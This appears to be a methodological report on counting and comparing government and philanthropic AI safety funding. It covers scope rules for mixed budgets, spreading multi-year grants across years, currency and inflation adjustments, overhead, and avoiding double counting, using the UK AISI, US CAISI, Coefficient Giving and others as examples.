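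The article also assigns $10m to US CAISI and then includes the AI Safety Institute's testing in the other $45m, although these are the new and old names of the same body. It describes the $55m as funding that NIST has "secured", which makes it sound new. But a March budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows that the agency's laboratory budget, excluding projects requested by members of Congress, fell by $13.25m that year to $843.9m. The $55m is probably a minimum for work that was mostly under way already.

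### What the new names changed

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. A reader comparing their budgets before and after the change needs to know whether the work changed too, since a new remit could change how much of the budget counts as safety spending even if the budget stayed the same.

In Britain, AISI's stated remit became narrower. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department covered. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. The remit still included the risk that AI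 models themselves become dangerous without anyone misusing them.

It is less clear how much of this was new. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) described these as the priorities that the staff had "always focussed on". By that account, the new name described existing work, and the main addition was the criminal misuse team. AISI's later activity fits this fairly well, since it still tests leading models and its Alignment Project funds outside research on making them safer.

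Most of this evidence comes from the government, which had reason to present the change as a clarification. A stronger test would compare AISI's staff time or spending by project before and after February 2025, but neither of Kyle's documents includes that breakdown. The available evidence supports treating AISI as a body working on model safety both before and after that date, with somewhat more work on misuse afterward.

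The wide definition includes research on bias, so a UK total based on it also has to count spending outside AISI. Kyle placed this research in initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

The US institute's new name replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation". The research, standards and testing that Congress funds there could include safety tests as well as standards that only help companies sell compatible products. There is less evidence than in the British case on whether the centre's daily work changed. Neither its name nor press coverage helps to classify it. In June 2026 Roll Call called it an "AI security center" in a headline and a "federal AI standards office" in the photo caption. Counting all of the centre's $10m as core is a reasonable working assumption, but it probably overstates the core total a little.

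### Whether testing counts as research

Anyone comparing spending on safety research in particular has to decide whether testing a model counts as research. Statisticians have long faced the same question about other kinds of testing. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring research and development (R&D), counts an activity as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

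Routine testing does not meet these criteria, even when researchers do it. Neither does maintaining national standards or calibrating instruments, which are typical tasks for a measurement agency like NIST. But if a testing laboratory's staff develop a new or much better test, that part of their work is R&D. In security software, developing new techniques is R&D, but checking a system by standard methods is not.

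The manual does not discuss tests of AI models, so the table below applies its rules by analogy. The last column uses the core definition, which counts testing whether or not it is research.

| Work | R&D? | Core safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new test for a dangerous ability | Yes | Yes |
| Running that test again on each new model, as a routine check | No | Yes |
| Using existing tests to study why a model's safeguards fail | Yes | Yes |
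| Checking an ordinary product against a standard for accuracy | No | No |

The second row is open to dispute. The OECD does not count a routine blood test as R&D, but it does count a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug. By convention, clinical trials before a drug's approval can also count, while later trials count only if they bring a further scientific or technical advance. An evaluator could argue that a new AI model resembles a new drug, because nobody knows what it can do until someone tests it. This argument is fairly strong for the first detailed study of a model with new abilities, but weak for a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests that staff run on every minor update.

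If a body does both kinds of work, the OECD's rule depends on the body's main activity. If it mainly does research, testing that supports the research counts, but testing for other needs does not. If it mainly does something else, statisticians should separate out the research and count only that. The first rule would probably apply to AISI, which describes itself as a research organisation, while the second would apply to NIST's standards and measurement services.

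Managing and distributing research grants is not R&D either, whether a ministry or a foundation does it. The grant pays for research at the organisation that performs it. A list of foundations' grants leaves out their staff costs, so a comparison of research spending that relies on one should also remove the cost of grant staff from AISI's budget.

These choices can change spending totals by large sums. The OECD warns that differences in how countries treat testing and standardisation significantly affect whether their R&D figures are comparable. The warning also applies to AI safety, where a government institute may report testing and research as one amount and a foundation may list them as separate grants.

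### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

Philanthropic programmes can be just as mixed. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme is led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026, Zaremba listed four areas for the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI* and wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130m in grants, but he did not say how much would go to each area.

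AI model safety is the only area that clearly belongs in the core total. It covers independent bodies to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research. Work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. This work fits the wide definition, which includes present-day harms.

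Biosecurity should get the same treatment here as in the UK package. Zaremba worries that people might use AI to design pathogens, but he prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures. In the earlier *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation's chair, Taylor, says the biosecurity work covers natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. Most of it is therefore general protection against disease, though a grant aimed at AI-designed pathogens would count as misuse defence.

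The cybersecurity area is closer to misuse defence, because Zaremba justifies it by how quickly AI is helping attackers. He expects to focus on important organisations that cannot afford to keep up. The grants could still pay for ordinary security improvements that these organisations needed anyway, so we cannot classify them until descriptions of individual grants are available.

Without a breakdown, the core share of the $130m is unknown. Nothing suggests that the Foundation divides the money equally among the four areas, which would give model safety $32.5m. Manifund's forecast that the Foundation will give $250m in 2026 needs the same caution, since it may include resilience grants that a stricter rule would exclude.

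The programme's scope has also changed. Taylor's note listed young people, biosecurity and model safety, and the later essay added cybersecurity. Someone comparing the programme's yearly totals could mistake the addition of a new subject for growth in safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation's website describes the programme even more broadly, as supporting technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks".

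### Whether security work should count

The argument for including security work is that safer models are only one way to prevent harm from AI. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment but now considers this only part of the problem. If criminals get around a model's safeguards, a well-defended hospital network or a quickly developed vaccine still limits the damage. Public health and national cyber defence are also natural areas for government funding, so leaving them out may hide where governments contribute most.

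The argument against counting these programmes as AI safety is that most of them would make sense without AI. Countries would still need disease surveillance for natural outbreaks and cyber defences against hackers. If helping to defend against AI-enabled attacks were enough to qualify, much of a country's health security and cybersecurity budget would count as AI safety. It would then be hard to tell from the total whether anyone is funding work on the AI systems themselves. Some security programmes also put AI agents into sensitive systems, which may create new risks while reducing old ones.

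A comparison that includes biosecurity has to include it on both sides. Manifund's $409m for Coefficient Giving leaves out that funder's dedicated biosecurity fund, so adding the UK's £165m for biosecurity to the public side would compare government spending on two subjects with philanthropic spending on one.

For a comparison of AI safety funding, the case against counting general security work is stronger. A security programme that would go ahead in roughly the same form if nobody could misuse AI belongs outside both the public and philanthropic totals, on a separate line for related security spending. A donor who cares mainly about AI-enabled pandemics can then still see what governments already spend on defences.

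### Three ways to divide a mixed budget

Once the categories are clear, there are three practical ways to divide a budget line that contains more than one kind of work. To see how they differ, suppose a fictional government cyber programme, Dogwood, has a budget of 10m. It spends 2m on testing whether attackers can take over the AI agents that help run power grids, 1m on stopping AI-written scams, and 7m on AI tools that repair old software.

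| Method | Core total | Wide total |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, by main purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed share of 25% | 2.5m | 2.5m |
| Project-by-project coding | 2m | 3m |

The all-or-nothing method assigns a whole budget line to the category that describes most of it. It is quick, and two people using the same documents will usually agree. The OECD similarly allows statisticians to treat most projects at a research institute as R&D without checking each one. But a small change in wording can move a very large sum between categories. The method also misses safety work inside a programme with another main purpose, such as the 2m in Dogwood.

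Counting a fixed percentage of each mixed budget line avoids these jumps, but the result looks more precise than it is because somebody has to choose the percentage. In the UK package, one could count all of AISI's £120m and a share of the £230m for the biosecurity lab and the two cyber programmes. A 10% share gives a total of £143m, 25% gives £177.5m and 50% gives £235m. The government's announcements give no reason to prefer any of these shares.

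A better basis for a share would be the extra cost that AI risk adds to a programme. The OECD applies similar reasoning to the first power station of a new design. Because the station produces electricity as well as knowledge, only the additional cost of its experimental features counts as R&D. For a vaccine programme, the equivalent would be the government's spending beyond what it would have spent if AI posed no biological risk. This is the right quantity in principle, but calculating it requires an estimate of that hypothetical budget.

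Project-by-project coding means reading the description of every grant, contract or internal project and applying the scope rule to each. It is the most accurate method when the descriptions are good, and other people can check the decisions. But it is slow, and it depends on records that new programmes do not yet have. For a large programme, a reasonable compromise is to code a random sample of projects and use it to estimate the percentage for a fixed share, with a margin of error.

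Philanthropic funders often publish individual grants, so researchers can usually code each one, while government announcements tend to give one amount for a whole programme. A comparison that codes grants but counts each public programme either entirely or not at all will tend to miss safety work inside public programmes with a broader purpose. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving a range for these programmes and by looking for contracts and project lists as agencies publish them.

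The all-or-nothing method is the best currently available for the UK package. It puts AISI's £120m in both totals and the other £295m on the separate security line. The NIST money should be entered as a range, with up to $10m in the core total and between $10m and $55m in the wide one. The OpenAI Foundation's $130m should stay out of the core total until the Foundation publishes enough about the grants to code them.

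## Converting multi-year announcements into annual spending

AISI's £120m belongs in the core total, but probably not all in one year. To assign a multi-year announcement or grant to the right years, an analyst can follow six steps:

1. Find the period the money covers. If nobody has published one, show the result for more than one plausible period.
2. Find out how much is new. An announcement may repeat an earlier promise, or include a budget that already existed.
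3. Spread the money over the period, using a published yearly split if there is one and equal parts if not.
4. Align the years, since financial years and calendar years overlap only partly.
5. Convert the yearly amounts into one currency.
6. Replace each plan with outturn once it is available.

### AISI's budget to 2030

The UK government has announced three large sums for AISI: £100m in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, £240m in 2025 and £120m in October 2026. Their total, £460m, is not AISI's budget for any period. The £100m was a one-off sum to start the taskforce, so it is a poor guide to yearly running costs. The total also leaves out the £66m for 2025-26, which is separate from the £240m.

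The £240m is the easiest to convert into annual spending. In October 2025, AISI's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published a table of its research plans that gave AISI £66m for 2025-26 and £60m for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £66m on AISI's website matches the plan for 2025-26, which ended in March 2026. According to a footnote, the funding is meant "to maintain current operations". So the £240m is AISI's ordinary budget for four years, with each year's funding 9% lower in cash terms than in 2025-26.

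DSIT's press release from the same day, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, would probably have given readers a different impression. It gave AISI's £240m as a single total, with no yearly split. AISI's budget was flat, while the department's total research budget was growing faster than inflation and funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, was due to rise from £220m to £400m a year by 2029-30.

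The £240m was not new in October 2025 either. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported it that June, when the government set departments' budgets for the following years, and DSIT mentioned it again in its July 2026 annual report. Anyone adding up announcements could count the same money three times and get £720m.

### The £120m and its missing period

HM Treasury called the £120m "additional", which suggests that it comes on top of the £60m a year. The announcement gives no period for the £120m, although it lists research on how AI will change jobs at £10m per year. City AM's Budget-day report, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), repeats the £120m without a period. Readers can look for a yearly split in the Budget document itself, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), which has chapters on policy decisions and government spending.

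An analyst who has only the announced total can estimate annual spending for two cases. Existing plans run to 2029-30, so the money could cover four financial years, starting with the current one, or three, starting in April 2027.

| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | With £120m over four years | With £120m over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026-27 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
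| 2027-28 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2028-29 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| 2029-30 | £60m | £90m | £100m |
| **Total from 2026-27** | **£240m** | **£360m** | **£360m** |

Something close to the three-year case seems more likely, because the Budget came almost seven months into 2026-27 and AISI would struggle to spend an extra £30m in the remaining five. In that case, the announcement makes little difference to a comparison for 2026, but raises AISI's budget by about two-thirds from 2027. Funding for the later years is less certain, because the Budget document refers to a coming spending review that could change it.

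Koopman reports a separate £40m for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That sum has no stated period either. Spread over three or four years, it would be about £10m to £13m a year.

### The search for AISI's outturn

Because 2025-26 is over, AISI's actual spending for that year should ideally replace the £66m plan. DSIT (2026) published its 2025-26 annual report and accounts in July 2026, but the financial review divides the department's £15.5bn of spending among 12 areas without listing AISI separately. The smallest area, the Geospatial Commission, spent £158.7m, more than twice AISI's planned budget.

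AISI's size is only part of the reason. A chart in the same report has separate entries for the media regulator Ofcom (£34m) and the Information Commissioner's Office (£11m), which both operate at arm's length from the department. AISI was a directorate inside the department, so its spending is part of some broader line. The report's performance sections mention AISI's funding only as the £240m planned for later years.

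Mid-year budget documents also lack a separate figure for AISI. UK departments record most research spending in their capital budgets. In its revised capital budget for 2025-26, DSIT listed 13 areas, none of them AISI, and put £966.2m under "Other costs".

A parliamentary question that asked for AISI's spending by name might produce the missing number. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer, split a £458.2m line from the previous year's accounts into seven parts, the smallest worth £12,000. That line did not include AISI, but the answer took only a week.

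Until someone asks for AISI's actual spending, the £66m has to stay in the comparison, labelled as a plan. DSIT warned that its planned figures were a guide and might not match actual spending, because it can move money between years and take it away from programmes that underspend. For example, DSIT planned £184m for ARIA in 2025-26 but reported spending £152m, or 17% less, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. A similar shortfall would put AISI's spending at about £55m. The department as a whole came closer to its plans, spending 1% less than its main capital limit.

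Even a published outturn figure needs checking for what it covers. Murray put 2024-25 spending on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, at £121.3m, but the annual report puts it at £153.3m. The figures probably differ because Murray's answer covers only capital spending in one budget line.

### A new department in the middle of the year

AISI changed departments three months into the 2026-27 financial year. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, a minister called its new department the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so AISI's spending may appear in future accounts under that name or "Cabinet Office".

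When a body moves between departments, the departments often revise their past figures as if the new arrangement had always existed. DSIT's latest accounts restate four earlier years for this reason, after DSIT took over the Government Cyber Directorate from the Cabinet Office. If the Cabinet Office does the same for AISI, its revised total for 2025-26 will include spending that is already in DSIT's published total for that year. Adding figures from both sets of accounts would then count AISI twice. It is safer to take every year's figure from one department's newest accounts, provided they show AISI separately.

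It is also not certain that the old plan still applies. According to Computer Weekly, the minister confirmed in a House of Lords debate that the main research funder would keep its £9.22bn budget, but the article mentions no equivalent promise for AISI. The Treasury's use of the word "additional" in October suggests, but does not prove, that the £60m a year survived the move.

### The stages of US CAISI's funding

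In the United States, the main risk is confusing stages of the budget process. Several amounts for US CAISI circulated in 2026, but only one was an amount it was allowed to spend.

| Stage | Amount for US CAISI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bill | $20m a year | Would permit Congress to provide money later |
| Withdrawn amendment | $100m | None |
| Budget request for fiscal 2027 | $28m, up from $11m | Asks Congress for money |
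| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Allows spending up to that amount |

A House committee approved the authorisation bill in June 2026. Even if it became law, appropriators could still provide less than $20m, or nothing specifically for the centre. The $100m amendment is evidence only of what some lawmakers wanted.

The 2027 request starts from $11m, slightly more than the $10m maximum that Congress set for 2026. This fits the earlier suspicion that the $10m is not the centre's whole budget, although the two figures may cover different costs. The gap is small, so a comparison for 2026 can use $10m and mention $11m in a note.

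Congress has not yet settled a figure for fiscal 2027 and has passed only a stopgap law that runs to 11 December. Such laws usually fund programmes at about the previous year's rate. At $10m a year, the 72 days from 1 October come to roughly $2m. Using the requested $28m would assume that Congress will agree to it, and NIST's request for 2026 was a poor guide to its appropriation.

### Canada's five-year allocation

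Canada's case is simpler because the government stated the period from the start. Its 2024 federal budget provided C$50m over five years for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. An even split gives C$10m a year, or about US$7m at an illustrative rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar. The Canadian institute's yearly funding is therefore similar to US CAISI's, although the Canadian headline figure is five times as large.

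Spending in the first year was probably below the average, because the government launched the institute in November 2024, more than seven months into Canada's financial year. Some of the first year's money may have moved to later years, so C$10m is a better estimate for the middle of the period than for 2024-25.

### Years, currencies and inflation

Most of the figures now cover one year, but not the same year. One solution is to blend financial years in proportion to their overlap with the calendar year. For the UK, calendar 2026 contains the last quarter of 2025-26 and the first three quarters of 2026-27. Leaving out the October money, AISI's figure is:

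¼ × £66m + ¾ × £60m = £61.5m

This is only £1.5m more than the plan for 2026-27, and the method assumes AISI spends evenly through the year. When a budget changes this little, it is simpler to choose the financial year with the most overlap and label it. UK 2026-27 and US fiscal 2026 both share nine months with calendar 2026. For calendar 2025, the closest US year is fiscal 2025, not the fiscal 2026 used in the first comparison.

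Currency conversion should come after the total is spread across years, so that each past year can use its own average exchange rate. Future years need a single assumed rate. At October's rate of $1.34 to the pound, £60m is about $80m, and a 5% change in the rate changes the result by $4m. Spreading the £120m over three years instead of four changes AISI's figure for 2027-28 by £10m, or about $13m, so the period deserves more attention than the exchange rate.

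Market exchange rates are suitable for comparing how much each funder pays, but less so for comparing how much research the money buys, because salaries differ between countries. A purchasing-power rate, which adjusts for local prices, would be better for the second comparison. However, general price indices are only a rough guide to the cost of AI researchers, who can move abroad or join a company.

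Inflation matters only when a comparison covers several years. If prices rose by 2% a year, AISI's £60m in 2029-30 would be worth about £55m in 2025-26 prices. Before the October money, AISI's plan was therefore a real cut of about 16% over four years, almost twice the cash cut.

### FAR.AI's three-year grant

The same steps work for philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving's $28.7m grant to FAR.AI averages about $9.6m a year over three years. If those years began in October 2025, the month after the award, an even monthly split would put about $2.4m in 2025, $9.6m in each of 2026 and 2027, and $7.2m in 2028.

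FAR.AI's own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, is consistent with these terms but does not confirm them. It names five principal supporters but does not give the size or length of any grant. If the total was only slightly above $30m, Coefficient supplied about 95% of it and the other four gave little.

The announcement helps estimate when the grant will be spent. In January 2026 FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to at least 30 over the next year, so its costs should rise during the grant. If spending followed the number of researchers, averaging 22.5 in the first year and 30 in each of the next two, the first year would use $7.8m and the others $10.4m each. An even split would overstate the first year by about a fifth, while counting the full grant in that year would give more than three times that year's estimated spending. The even split is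 good enough for most comparisons.

### How Manifund forecasts Longview's year

Longview Philanthropy's figure for 2026 has the opposite problem, because it extrapolates a full year from part of one. Manifund's forecast is $350m. The compiler took the growth over about half a year in the total Longview has directed since it began and doubled it, which implies that the growth was about $175m.

Doubling the first-half total assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first. But large donations arrive irregularly, and a single one could account for much of the growth. If Longview directed no money in the second half, its total for 2026 would be $175m.

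An organisation may update its cumulative total well after the money moves, so the difference between two totals published six months apart may not represent six months of giving. If the $175m built up over seven months, the annual rate would be $300m, and if it built up over five, the rate would be $420m. The cumulative total may also include the nuclear weapons programme, as Longview's 2025 total did.

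Longview's earlier target for 2026 was $200m. Given that target and the half-year growth, a range of $175m to $350m is more defensible than the forecast alone. Once the year ends, a count of Longview's grants should replace these estimates.

### Counting at award or over the term

Counting grants in the year funders award them is the right way to find out what funders decided that year. It quickly picks up a new donor or a change of priorities, so it also suits an advocate who wants to know whether philanthropy is growing. But it makes support look irregular. Coefficient's grant to FAR.AI counts as $28.7m in 2025 and nothing in the next two years, although it would pay for researchers in all three years.

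Spreading grants over their terms is better for estimating how much work the money supports in a given year, and how much a field would lose if a funder left. Even if Coefficient had stopped making awards at the end of 2025, FAR.AI would still have most of its grant to spend. Annual totals calculated this way are slow to reflect new funding decisions, and calculating them requires knowing how long each grant lasts.

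Spreading grants over their terms also requires data from earlier years. Removing two-thirds of every three-year grant awarded in 2025 would make that year's total too low unless the analyst also added the shares of older grants that were still running. Coefficient's own totals for technical safety, security and field-building were $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025. If every grant lasted two years, with half the money counted in the year of the award and half in the next, the 2025 figure would be half of each total, or about $260m, which is 26% below the total by award. The real difference depends on the actual mix of grant lengths.

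Mixing the two methods can be more misleading than using either one alone. In 2025 Coefficient's public awards came to $409m and AISI's budget for the year was about $88m, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Ministers also promised AISI £240m, or about $322m, that year for the following four years. Comparing Coefficient's awards with that promise gives a ratio of 1.3 to 1. The second comparison is inexact because a spending review plan is less binding than a signed grant, but it is closer to like with like than the first, which compares several years of some philanthropic grants with a single year of a government institute's budget.

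## Comparing in-house teams with external grants, and counting shared money once

AISI's budget covers almost everything the institute does, including the staff who run its grant programmes. Coefficient Giving's grant total covers its grantees' work but not the staff who choose the grantees. The two totals therefore include different costs, even when an analyst applies the same scope rule to both and compares the same years.

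### What the totals include

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size its website does not give. Part of their work is awarding grants. The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside research, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed all the applications, helped 101 shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets, and put the full proposals through expert review before choosing 60. AISI's researchers can also advise the winners (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). A foundation's grant list would show the 60 awards but none of this staff work.

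US CAISI's costs are easier to see because NIST itemised the increase it wants for the centre. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16.1m on top of an existing $11m. That would bring the centre's funding to $27m, slightly less than the $28m figure that has also circulated.

| Part of the requested increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay | $3.7m |
| Staff benefits | $1.4m |
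| Research contracts | $3.0m |
| Other services and goods from outside suppliers and federal bodies | $2.7m |
| Equipment, upkeep and supplies | $2.4m |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9m |
| Grants | $0.8m |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.1m |

The money would create 34 posts, though NIST expects to fill only the equivalent of 25 full-time posts in the first year. Per full-time worker, pay and benefits come to $203,000 and the whole increase comes to $642,000, so counting only pay and benefits would miss about two-thirds of the cost.

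Both institutes' budgets leave out some costs. NIST has central offices for human resources, finance, purchasing, IT and buildings, and Congress funds NIST's facilities through a separate account, which included $128m for maintenance and major repairs in fiscal 2026. The laboratories do pay a few central costs. Their 2027 request includes an extra $5.6m for the Commerce Department's working capital fund, which charges the department's agencies for shared services.

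AISI probably has a similar arrangement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised an AISI post for a pay specialist at £44,620, plus £12,926 towards a pension, so AISI has some support staff of its own. But its staff work in government offices, and the Cabinet Office supplies the records for fraud checks on recruits. The parent department's budget probably covers much of the rent, IT and legal advice, so AISI costs taxpayers somewhat more than its own budget. This extra cost may have changed when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

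NIST's submission also shows that an agency's budget can differ greatly from what it uses. Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51m for fiscal 2025, but NIST obligated, or legally committed, only $38.2m to salaries, contracts and grants. For 2026 the programme has $56m, but NIST expects to obligate $70m because it can use money left over from earlier. The $38.2m is the better figure for comparing activity in 2025, while the $51m better reflects what Congress decided.

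On the philanthropic side, Manifund's bulletin puts Coefficient's AI safety staff at about 70 people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also mentions plans to hire about 70 people in 2026, but that figure covers all its causes. The letter doesn't include operating costs, and a single public tax filing might not show them either, because Coefficient is a limited liability company with several tax-exempt affiliates, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

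If each of the 70 staff costs between $200,000 and $400,000 a year, including office and support costs, the team costs roughly $14m to $28m a year. That is 3% to 7% of the $409m in grants that Manifund counted for 2025. Other funders have far fewer staff. Ten of them had 39 in total, according to a summer 2026 edition of the bulletin. Adding staff costs to the philanthropic total is right in principle, but it changes the comparison much less than the choice of scope rule does.

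A funder with a small staff can look cheaper to run than it is, because some of its running costs are inside its grant total. According to the letter, the big funders that move much more money per employee than Coefficient tend to regrant more. The recipients then need grantmakers too, whose salaries come out of the grant.

### Overhead inside a grant

Grants also usually cover some of the grantee's overhead, which is the cost of things that projects share, such as managers, accountants and insurance. An overhead rate is this cost as a percentage of the direct cost of the work.

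For example, Siviq, which reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, lists $2,647,359 of programme costs and $275,139 of management costs for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. ProPublica gives the same total for 2024. Dividing management costs by programme costs gives an overhead rate of 10.4%. A funder that wanted to buy $1m of programme work from Redwood and pay its full share of management costs would have to give about $1.1m.

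Even this simple rate depends on which costs are counted. Redwood gave $250,000 to a new organisation, Constellation Research Center, when the two separated. If the programme costs include that transfer, leaving it out raises the rate to 11.5%. Nonprofits also differ in whether they count an office manager's or a recruiter's pay as a management cost, so a low rate may reflect how costs are classified more than how carefully money is spent.

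Universities often charge much more for overhead. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, set no special limit on overhead in its call for AI safety proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could have a total budget of up to $800,000. At an assumed overhead rate of 50% of direct costs, that would leave about $533,000 for the research itself. Two grants of the same size can therefore fund quite different amounts of work, even if salaries are the same.

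### The cost of one researcher

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its technical pay bands in a job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. A researcher in the middle of the third of five levels earns £110,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £17,900. Applying that percentage to the full £110,000 would overstate the contribution by about £14,000. Employer's national insurance, assuming 15% of pay above £5,000, adds £15,750. Employing this person costs about £143,600 ($192,000) a year.

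US CAISI would pay a researcher at the lower of its two senior grades $143,913. Adding benefits at 37% of pay, the rate across the whole request, brings the cost to $197,000, almost the same as at AISI.

METR is the closest match among grant-funded nonprofits. It studies whether developers could lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which overlaps with AISI's work, and donations supply nearly all its income. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that six technical staff listed in METR's 2024 tax filing received an average of $221,000, including what two of them received from related organisations. Payroll taxes at 2024 rates and other benefits bring the average employment cost to about $240,000.

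These figures leave out managers, offices, computing and everything else a researcher needs. One way to include them is to divide an organisation's total spending by its total pay, then multiply a researcher's pay by the result. METR spent $8,234,524 in 2024, of which $4,080,637 was pay, so each dollar of pay came with about $2.02 of spending. AISI does not publish its total pay, and the calculation for it needs more assumptions:

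1. AISI spends the £66m planned for 2025-26, including £5m on grants. The £5m spreads the £15m on its website over three years.
2. It has either 100 or 150 technical staff, who earn £110,000 on average.
3. It has 100 other staff, who earn £44,620 like the pay specialist.
4. METR made no grants from its $8.2m, and its typical researcher earns as much as the six in the filing.
5. In both organisations, other costs are proportional to pay.
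6. A pound is worth $1.34, and pay needs no adjustment between 2024 and 2026.

| | AISI with 100 technical staff | AISI with 150 technical staff | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's pay | £110,000 ($147,000) | £110,000 ($147,000) | $221,000 |
| Spending, excluding grants | £61m | £61m | $8.2m |
| Total pay | £15.5m | £21.0m | $4.1m |
| Spending per unit of pay | 3.95 | 2.91 | 2.02 |
| **Full cost of one researcher** | **£434,000 ($582,000)** | **£320,000 ($429,000)** | **$446,000** |

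METR's researcher earns 50% more than AISI's, but METR's full cost falls within AISI's range. The assumptions about AISI's headcount are the weakest. Removing all £15m of grants from a single year would lower both AISI results by about a sixth. AISI's high ratio of spending to pay is at least plausible, since the ratio in US CAISI's request is 4.3, although an expanding team buys a lot of equipment in its first year.

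The METR figure also has problems. Tax filings name officers and the best-paid employees, so the average for the six is probably higher than the average for all METR researchers. METR also seems to have started 2024 with no net assets, because its net assets at the end of the year equalled its surplus for the year, and a new organisation's costs may not be typical.

A fixed salary budget would hire more people at AISI's rates than at METR's, but the pay gap is very weak evidence of how much research either organisation produces. The two may hire people of different seniority, and AISI's staff also brief policymakers and test models for government. AISI can offer candidates early access to unreleased models and a generous pension, which may let it recruit good people on lower salaries. The table also leaves out the parent department's costs.

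Some future growth in philanthropic spending may also go to higher salaries rather than more staff. According to the CEO letter, some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, so Coefficient is considering changes to make its own pay more competitive and expects to help other AI safety organisations do the same. At an organisation like METR, where pay is half of all spending, a 20% pay rise would increase costs by 10% without adding any researchers.

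### Counting by funder or by performer

There are two sound ways to count money that passes between organisations. Counting by funder means adding up what each funder provides from its own resources. Counting by performer means adding up what the people doing the work spend, then identifying where that money came from. Both methods give the same total when they cover the same work and period.

The OECD strongly recommends counting by performer for research statistics, because the performer knows whether the money went on research and in which year. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* divides a performer's money into internal funds, which it controls and can choose to spend on research, and external funds, which others give it for research. AISI's own budget is internal when its staff do the research. A grant to METR for research is external, even if METR is free to choose the projects.

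A gift that comes with no requirement or expectation of research counts as internal funding if the recipient decides to spend it on research. For AI safety, this rule could hide a foundation's role, because a university that used an unrestricted donation to hire a safety researcher would report its own funds as the source. Measuring how much the field depends on donors would require tracing that money back to the donor.

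Governments often count research spending by funder instead, because their budgets are available long before surveys of the groups that perform the research. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) describes how statisticians identify budget lines that may support research and estimate how much of each goes to it. Counting by funder is also more practical for AI safety, because counting by performer would require accounts from every research group in the field.

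Adding a figure from one kind of count to a figure from another can count the same money twice. In an example with the same invented organisations, the foundation Alder gives 2m to a grant fund at the government institute Cedar. Cedar adds 3m of its own, and the whole 5m goes to the research group Birch, which spends it on research.

| Method | Alder | Cedar | Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
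| By funder | 2m | 3m | 0 | 5m |
| By performer | 0 | 0 | 5m | 5m |
| Every published figure | 2m | 5m | 5m | 12m |

The last row is easy to produce by accident, because all three organisations can truthfully publish those amounts. The OECD's remedy is for intermediaries to exclude from their own research totals any money they pass on. Adding the more than $30m that FAR.AI announced to Coefficient's grant list would also count $28.7m twice, because the list already includes that part of it.

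### Where the Alignment Project's £27m came from

The Alignment Project is a real version of Cedar's fund. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15m and announced another £12m in February 2026, bringing the total to £27m. The UK government described this money as "now available" and planned a second round of grants for that summer, so the first 60 projects probably did not receive all of it.

The Alignment Project lists 16 backers on its website but gives no amounts. Five are public bodies: AISI itself, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are companies. Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy count as philanthropic. The website also mentions venture capital but doesn't identify which backers provide it,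 so Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures are hard to classify.

The last of the 16 is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity funded by both governments and private donors. Here it seems to be passing on public money. Davidson wrote for CIFAR that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was contributing up to $1m through CIFAR for research in Canada. The website may therefore list a single contribution under two names.

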